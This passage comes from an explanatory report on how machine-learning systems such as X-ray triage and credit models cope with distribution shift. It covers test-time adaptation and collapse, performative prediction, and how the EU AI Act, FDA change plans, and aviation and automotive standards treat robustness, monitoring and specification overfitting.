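On ImageNet-C, TENT reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for normalisation alone. But it raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, because TENT adapts a model using the model's own predictions, and most of these were already wrong.

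### Collapse over long streams

Early tests of adaptation were short and restarted the model from its original weights for each type and strength of damage, whereas a product would run for months. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of damage gradually turns into another, much as fog turns to rain. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty.

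| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

TENT ended up far worse than a model that never adapted, a failure researchers call collapse. The model trains on its own wrong answers, which makes similar ones more likely, until it assigns almost everything to a few classes. Normalisation alone doesn't collapse, because it doesn't learn from the predictions and starts afresh with every batch. EATA ignores uncertain and repetitive pictures and keeps the weights close to the original ones. It didn't collapse here, but with a vision transformer it fell below the unadapted model on the medium streams, at 38.5% against 42.0%. RDumb makes similar updates and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps.

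Collapse is also hard to notice without labels. TENT makes a model more confident whether it is right or wrong, so an error estimate based on confidence could be close to zero even when the model has stopped working.

Work from 2026 has improved the remedies but not removed the problem. Many methods use a "teacher", a second copy of the network that supplies the answers from which the adapting "student" learns. After each step, the teacher's weights typically become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gradual updating only postpones collapse. The original weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps, but less than 0.01% after 10,000, by which point the student's accumulated errors have replaced them. On the streams from Press and colleagues,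 one such method reached 1.6% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for the unadapted model and 27.2% for the same method with a teacher that never changed.

Their results also make it hard to decide how long a test should be. A teacher model that was updated ten times more slowly did better than the frozen one when a sequence of corrupted images was repeated 20 times, but far worse at 100 repetitions, so a provider who stopped testing at 20 would have chosen the version that later fails.

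Other researchers try to reset the model only when necessary. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when it detects drift in the predictions, and gains 2 to 3 points over RDumb on the medium streams. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes a reset when the predictions concentrate on fewer classes than usual. The method resets the layers nearest the output, where the damage starts, and more layers if the concentration is severe. The paper reports a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard streams, where RDumb was right less than 10% of the time. In a hospital, though, a real outbreak of pneumonia would also concentrate the predictions on one class, so this signal might trigger a reset when the model is working properly.

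### When predictions change the outcome

Some shifts come from the model's own use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, repeated retraining means:

θ_(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

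A model is performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it, because it is already the best model for the data it helps to produce.

Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and higher interest causes some borrowers to default. Without this effect, 4% would default. Each predicted percentage point adds k points to the actual rate:

actual default rate = 4% + k · predicted default rate

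The lender retrains every year and predicts the rate it saw the year before.

| Year | Predicted (k = 0.5) | Actual (k = 0.5) | Predicted (k = 1.2) | Actual (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 7.5% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |

When k is 0.5, the figures settle at 8%. When k is 1.2, each retraining makes matters worse until the lender runs out of customers or reaches a legal limit on interest. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε be the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the model. If the loss is γ-strongly convex (its curvature is at least γ) and β-smooth (its slope changes at a rate of at most β), retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β. In the example, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is k. Neural networks generally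 don't have losses that meet these conditions, so the theorem gives their developers no guarantee.

A stable model can still be a bad one. At 8% the lender's predictions are exactly right, so monitoring would detect no errors, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the lender's own prices. Error rates can also mislead in medicine. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records would learn to predict that similar patients are not at risk.

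Nolte and colleagues interpret the feedback-loop clause in Article 15, which covers systems that continue to learn, as referring to online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as data arrive. The lender in the example retrains once a year and uses a fixed model in between. On this reading, its system may fall only under the general duty of consistent performance, even though its feedback loop is the kind that gets worse with every update. A sensible guideline would apply the clause to any planned cycle of retraining on data that the system has influenced.

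### Monitoring and modification under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the AI system's risks and based on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Providers must collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources throughout the AI system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The article doesn't name a method, so a provider could meet its wording by charting input drift. But such charts can miss serious failures, so a plan for an X-ray model should include a steady supply of true labels.

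Measuring performance after release need not take much labelling. If doctors label 100 randomly chosen X-rays a month, the provider has 1,200 after a year, enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within about 1.7 points. The doctors should make their diagnosis before they see the model's. The provider depends on the hospital to collect these labels. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospital, to monitor the system according to its instructions for use and to pass on relevant information, so the provider can write the sampling into the instructions.

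A repair that counts as a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For most uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, while the maker of X-ray software has to go back to an outside body. A hospital that makes a substantial modification on its own becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes over the provider's duties.

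Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The same is probably true of planned yearly retraining of a fixed model, because the definition in Article 3 excludes anything planned in the initial assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be. "We will retrain when necessary" can hardly be enough, since nobody could judge from it how the system will perform.

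### The American model for planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out such plans in more detail for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. In its final guidance on AI software, from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users.

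For the X-ray model, a plan might allow the manufacturer to add images from new scanners to the training data. The protocol could require a sensitivity of at least 85% on a test set that the developers never use for training, with no significant fall on any scanner already covered. If a retrained version fails, hospitals keep the old one. A European provider could include much the same plan in its technical documentation, although the AI Act doesn't guarantee that an assessor will accept it.

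The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, so it doesn't rule out a device that adapts by itself. But it calls for the manufacturer to specify and test changes beforehand, which suits scheduled retraining much better than TENT.

### Why test-time adaptation fits badly

A provider could describe TENT's update rule precisely in advance, but not the models it will produce, because those depend on which patients arrive. With batches of 64, a hospital that processes 10,000 X-rays creates about 156 versions of the model, and every hospital creates different ones. Testing each version on 2,000 labelled X-rays would mean running the model on about 31 test images for every patient. If a patient suffers harm, investigators need the exact weights from that moment, so the provider also has to store them or be able to reconstruct them.

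TENT continues to learn after release, but the feedback-loop clause describes its main danger poorly, because TENT's outputs influence its weights rather than its later inputs. Those weight updates can make the model collapse even if its predictions don't affect the patients or the scanner. The requirement of consistent performance covers this failure more directly.

A provider that still wants to use adaptation could state in its plan that it will update only the scales and offsets, restore the original weights every night, and test the adapted model on labelled X-rays before each reset. The resets would limit how far errors can build up, and the tests would show whether the model had collapsed. The provider would still need labels from the new scanner to tell whether the adaptation was helping there.

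Using normalisation alone would avoid most of the legal difficulty, since the weights never change and the provider can test the procedure before release. It also gave a worthwhile gain on all three streams. But the result for one patient depends on the other patients in the batch, so the same X-ray could lead to a different diagnosis on a different day.

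## Does a robust model make a compliant system?

A robust model can still be part of a system that breaches Article 15, because the article applies to the whole system. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but are not AI systems on their own. Most of the research so far concerns only the model. A hospital, for example, buys the model along with the software that adjusts each image beforehand, the screen that shows the result, and the rules for what happens when the model gives no answer.

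Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system. Their main evidence is paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate targets of attack. Paragraph 4, on robustness, has no such list, so the argument there is partly an analogy. But paragraph 4 does mention backup plans, which only make sense for something larger than a model. They don't give a method for combining the results, though they suggest a formal description of the evaluation that covers how the parts depend on each other.

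### A good model with a good detector

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, and 50 of them show a collapsed lung. A triage system moves X-rays it flags as urgent to the front of the doctors' queue. In separate tests, the model identifies 90% of collapsed lungs, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs accepts 95% of ordinary X-rays. If the two results were independent, 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung would pass both steps and reach the front.

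However, the sickest patients often can't stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, at an odd angle and with cables across the chest. The detector classes these images as unfamiliar. It withholds 50 X-rays in total, as its specification allows, but 20 of them show a collapsed lung. The model gives no answer for these, so the software leaves them in the ordinary queue. The model recognises 27 of the other 30 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, so only 27 of the 50 urgent X-rays, or 54%, reach the front of the queue.

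Both components have passed their tests. The fault is in a line of ordinary software that treats "no answer" as "not urgent". If the system sent withheld X-rays to the front instead, 47 of the 50 urgent X-rays (94%) would get there, along with 30 withheld X-rays that aren't urgent.

Nobody could have calculated the 54% from the two test results, because neither shows which patients the detector withholds. A provider therefore has to test the assembled system on a realistic stream of patients and measure how soon a doctor sees an urgent X-ray, since that is what the hospital cares about. The provider still has to test the parts separately, because the 54% alone doesn't show which part to repair.

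### Backups and people

The same dependence limits redundancy. If two models each miss 10% of collapsed lungs and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one only 1% of the time. If both tend to fail on X-rays of patients in bed, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the second model would add nothing. The provider can measure the overlap by running both models on the same few hundred urgent X-rays and counting the collapsed lungs that both miss.

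The usual backup is a person. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and calls for training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

Abnormal conditions are a problem because a distribution shift affects many inputs at once. Suppose doctors can review 60 withheld X-rays a day, and the system normally withholds 50. If a new scanner raises the number withheld to 200, the backlog grows by 140 a day, and the hospital can no longer rely on the doctors as a backup when it needs one.

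EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A triage system doesn't meet that condition, because its output is the order of the queue. A doctor eventually reads every X-ray, but nobody verifies the order before patients have waited.

### When has a provider done enough?

Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the remaining risks, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning about patients in bed is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the queue. The provider must judge the residual risk, which is the risk left after these steps, to be acceptable.

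The Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Safety engineers often use a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires further improvements until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose €100,000 of additional training data for a common portable machine would prevent eight delayed diagnoses a year at each of 50 hospitals. Preventing each of those 400 delays would cost €250 in the first year, and a provider would struggle to justify not buying the data. If the same sum covered a scanner that only one hospital uses and prevented two delays a year, preventing each delay would cost €50,000 in the first year. The provider could instead exclude that scanner from the system's intended purpose. The comparison is harder for a credit-scoring model, whose errors may harm people's rights as well as their health or finances.

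Article 8 also makes the requirements depend on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In standards work, as Tamponi and colleagues explain, this means widely accepted good practice at a given time, whereas researchers often use "state of the art" for the best score on a benchmark. It is therefore hard to say whether methods such as IRM and DANN qualify, because experts know them well but they have mostly failed to beat ordinary training (ERM) in careful comparisons.

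A provider could argue that using one of these methods shows it followed the state of the art. They are well known, and an assessor would recognise them as serious attempts to improve robustness. Comparisons of the methods also have gaps, since most DomainBed datasets don't penalise models for relying on shortcuts.

The opposing argument is that Article 8 concerns how a system meets the requirements, and a method that adds no resilience doesn't help the system meet them. A provider could add the IRM penalty with a weight so small that it hardly changes the model, then cite the method in its documentation. An assessor who accepted this would be rewarding the documentation rather than any added resilience. Another provider with a carefully tuned ERM model might look negligent even if its model did better at new hospitals.

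The second argument is stronger. After years of comparisons, experts generally acknowledge that well-tuned ERM is hard to beat. Good practice now would mean varied training data, suitable pretraining, perhaps weight averaging, and tests at hospitals that supplied no training data. A specialised method, such as GroupDRO for a known shortcut, belongs in the compliance case if it beats ERM in those tests.

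The state of the art also limits what the law can require, since providers can't use methods that don't exist. But a risk isn't acceptable just because no existing method removes it. If the best available model misses 30% of collapsed lungs at small clinics, the provider may have to exclude small clinics or not sell the system at all. Nolte and colleagues add that providers have to reassess the appropriate level regularly, so a choice that was defensible in 2026 may not be in 2030.

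### Aviation

Aviation and road transport have worked on these questions for longer. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the AI Act leaves to their own safety laws. But the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

EASA's approach, set out in a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024, adds a level between the model and the system called the "AI/ML constituent". A constituent consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. In the triage example, it would group the model with the image adjustment and perhaps the detector, so engineers could test them together before testing the whole system.

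The operational domain describes where and how the whole system will work. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the constituent in more detail, and guides the choice of training data and monitoring in service. These conditions can depend on each other. For example, a landing camera might need 500 metres of visibility at noon but 2,000 metres at dusk, so separate limits for light and visibility would be too strict or too lax.

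Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list possible ODD limits such as altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area on the map. They also call for checking, during operation, both the environmental conditions and whether these match the training distribution. An altimeter or a clock can check some of the limits without the model. This is much more reliable than using a neural network to detect unfamiliar images, but it can't reveal an unusual object on the runway at an approved altitude and time.

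EASA also expects developers to plan for degraded modes, in which the AI doesn't perform as it should. If they can't fully explain or verify a model, they may have to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. Above all, EASA limits where learned models may be used. It will at first not accept supervised learning in aircraft software at the two highest criticality levels, because there is no way yet to meet some of its hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, it names bounds on generalisation as one of the least mature areas. The 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval, which excludes test-time adaptation such as TENT.

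This approach matches the permitted use to the available evidence, but it is incomplete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the constituent. For example, developers still have to turn a requirement to detect people on a landing site into a list of heights, clothes, shadows and camera angles.

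Most of this is not yet law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as the first step in a longer rulemaking task. EASA (2026) put a third issue of the concept paper out for comment until August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with no person present.

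### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for carmakers, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes failures in which nothing is broken. For example, software may fail to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky even though the camera, like a hospital's new scanner, has no fault in the ordinary sense. The wording of Article 15 doesn't clearly cover such cases.

Under the standard, developers specify the conditions of use and look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet road, that could lead to dangerous behaviour. They can then improve the sensors, restrict where the function works or have the system hand control to the driver. They test known dangerous scenarios directly and try to find unknown ones through broader testing and experience on the road. They have to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and keep watching for new triggering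 conditions after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI components. Developers derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the training data, add protective measures around the model, and argue, with evidence, that the result is safe enough. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO can later replace with a full standard. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a single pass mark for all vehicles.

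The United Nations has gone further with rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they must also test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its performance after release. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. This resembles the comparison with doctors in the X-ray example, but testers still need a measurable definition of "competent".

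The UN rules also rely on an ODD, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines as the conditions under which a driving feature is designed to operate. Under a drafting proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, expanding to a new area within the existing ODD might not require changing the ODD, as long as the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. But the safety case would need an amendment if traffic laws or driver behaviour differ from those for which the manufacturer has shown compliance.

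The same distinction could apply to hospitals. A new hospital might need only a short local check if the provider has already tested the system on its type of scanner and patient population. A hospital that defines pneumonia differently is more like a country with different traffic laws, and would need new evidence even if its X-rays looked identical.

When an automated vehicle can't continue, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on an attentive driver. The UN drafts call the result a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop in a safe place. China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026, similarly requires a car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if it asks a person to take over and they don't respond, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

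By contrast, the UN rules for driver assistance, as reproduced by EUR-Lex, keep the driver in control at all times because the system may not recognise some environmental conditions. The driver therefore has to detect any shift, but may have stopped paying close attention because the system usually works.

The UN rules on automated driving include a binding regulation on vehicle approval, No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after their adoption, which is too early for No. 185. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive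 validation of the technology.

A hospital can't copy these fallbacks directly. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can often stop. A triage system can always return to the ordinary queue, but a patient with a collapsed lung may then wait for hours.

### A compliance file for an X-ray triage system

Suppose a provider wants to sell the triage system, with the queue corrected, to hospitals across the EU. Its intended purpose is to find possible collapsed lungs in adults X-rayed from the front on six types of scanner, including portable ones. A doctor reads every X-ray later. The file might look like this:

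| Duty | Method | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | List hazards; send withheld X-rays to the front | In a month's trial, 47 of 50 urgent X-rays reach the front | Hazards missing from the list |
| Data (Article 10) | Train on X-rays from 12 hospitals, including untreated patients without chest tubes | Number of cases by hospital, scanner, age and treatment | Whether future customers resemble these hospitals |
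| Instructions (Article 13) | State tested performance and excluded uses | Results for each scanner and age group | Whether staff follow the instructions |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Simulate a normal day and one with four times as many withheld X-rays | Waiting times and errors that doctors correct | How carefully doctors check after a year of use |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Compare ERM with alternatives; test the chosen model at 10 new hospitals | Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, for each scanner and hospital | Performance at untested hospitals and under unforeseen shifts |
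| Fallback (Article 15) | Check scanner and age from the image file; use a classifier for foreseeable wrong inputs | Share of wrong inputs caught and valid X-rays withheld | Unanticipated diseases that resemble familiar ones |
| Consistency and monitoring (Articles 15 and 72) | Label a random sample every month; collect all confirmed collapsed lungs | Error rate and sensitivity over time | Performance between a change and its detection |

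Suppose the provider requires the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 85% on every scanner. It tests 200 cases of collapsed lung from each. Sensitivity is 92% on five scanners, with a lower end of about 88%. On the sixth, sensitivity is 88%, but the lower end is only 83.5%, which misses the requirement. The provider can leave that scanner out of the intended purpose or collect more cases. If sensitivity stayed at 88%, the provider would need about 450 cases in total from that scanner.

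Testing at the ten new hospitals improves the evidence but doesn't prove that the system is safe at an eleventh. A short test at each new customer, before the system affects real patients, would partly close this gap.

Monitoring also needs more than a random sample. If doctors label 100 random X-rays a month, only about five will show a collapsed lung. After a year there will be 60, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 7.6 points. A doctor reads every X-ray anyway, so the hospital could report all 600 confirmed collapsed lungs a year, which would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points. But some doctors will have seen the system's flag before making their diagnosis, so the provider still needs the random sample, read without the flag, to check for bias.

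The provider can plan future retraining in the same file, much as American manufacturers do in their change plans. The outside body assessing the file should be able to rerun at least some of the tests on X-rays the provider has never seen.

### When the metric becomes the goal

A system can do well on its documented tests and still be bad if the provider designed it to pass those particular tests. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) call this specification overfitting in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. Developers focus so much on a specified metric that the system gets worse at its task or at the broader requirement the metric was meant to represent. The performance drop under distribution shift is only one possible metric for the robustness requirement.

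Suppose 80% of patients are under 75, and the provider allows average accuracy to drop by at most 6 points at a new hospital. It compares two versions:

| Patients | Version 1, familiar hospitals | Version 1, new hospital | Version 2, familiar hospitals | Version 2, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 94% | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| 75 and over | 84% | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| All | 92% | 84% | 89.2% | 84% |

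Version 1's accuracy drops by 8 points, so it fails, while version 2's drops by 5.2 points, so it passes. A provider that tried only to minimise the drop would choose version 2, even though it is no more accurate overall at the new hospital and is worse for older patients at both hospitals.

Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers, published from 2018 to mid-2023, that measured an additional property such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve that property, and 48 studied how this affected other metrics. But 59 gave no advice on how to use the results during development, and only one gave a concrete recommendation that would improve the system overall. The survey covers the most cited papers from a keyword search, so it is evidence about prominent research, not company practice.

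They argue that the AI Act assumes every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adapting a system to meet a specification won't harm its overall performance. The second criticism is a little harsh, because Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy and Article 9 requires a balance between measures. A provider that damages one property to improve another therefore can't rely on the Act's text. But if a harmonised standard specified only the performance drop, version 2 would have a considerable legal advantage over version 1.

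Fairness makes the choice harder. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act's rules on technical documentation call for accuracy figures for specific groups as well as overall. Researchers still disagree about whether robustness and fairness conflict or support each other. Giving more weight to the worst-performing group can lower average accuracy, as GroupDRO did in its original tests. A detector can also improve average accuracy by withholding answers mainly for older patients, who may then wait longer, so the provider should also report withheld answers by group.

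Providers can also choose whichever metric makes their system look best. Nolte and colleagues compare this to "fairness hacking", in which developers select a favourable measure of fairness. Setting the metric before testing helps, but providers can still train their systems to pass a known test. If a standard listed six kinds of blur and noise, a provider could train on all six and pass without improving performance on images from a new scanner. An assessor could guard against this by testing systems on X-rays from undisclosed hospitals and replacing the X-rays regularly.

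### Would layered standards help?

The layered standards that Tamponi and colleagues propose would make such narrow tests less likely. Below the general standards, each sector would have a taxonomy of the changes its systems may face, with their causes and possible remedies. The taxonomy would account for the use, the data and the type of model at each stage of development. For chest X-rays, one entry could cover the unusual angles that portable machines produce in very ill patients, and the risk that a detector withholds those images.

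A shared repository would contain recommended tests, suitable benchmarks and providers' experience, and providers could also propose new methods. The standards bodies could update it faster than a formal standard. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings under Article 57 of the AI Act where providers can test systems in realistic conditions. Tamponi and colleagues want sandboxes for particular sectors, because a hospital and a bank need different data and expertise.

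One objection is that sector standards could fragment the rules. The Commission's Joint Research Centre would probably agree, given its preference for a few general standards. Software that schedules hospital staff, for example, could fall under rules for both health care and employment. Tamponi and colleagues reply that sector standards won't conflict if they build on common ones. That would prevent different definitions of robustness, but the tests could still differ, and a small company would have to pay for both.

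Time is a more serious problem, because waiting for a complete set of sector standards would leave providers without guidance for years. Aviation has a specialised agency, long experience of certification and fairly few manufacturers, yet its AI specifications are still proposals. Many uses in Annex III, such as hiring and exam scoring, have no comparable agency.

The taxonomy could become another target for specification overfitting, because a provider might test every listed change and stop looking for others. Tamponi and colleagues want the taxonomy to be exhaustive for each sector, although they accept that identifying every risk is unrealistic. The standard would therefore have to require providers to search for unlisted changes, as ISO 21448 does with unknown scenarios.

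Finally, providers have little reason to put their failures in a shared repository, and an incentive to recommend tests that their products pass. The repository's entries would also be informative only, so following them would not create a presumption of compliance. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, so authorities could supply the missing failures by publishing the causes without naming the companies. The next provider could then read about portable X-rays stuck in the wrong queue before making the same mistake, without waiting for a new standard.
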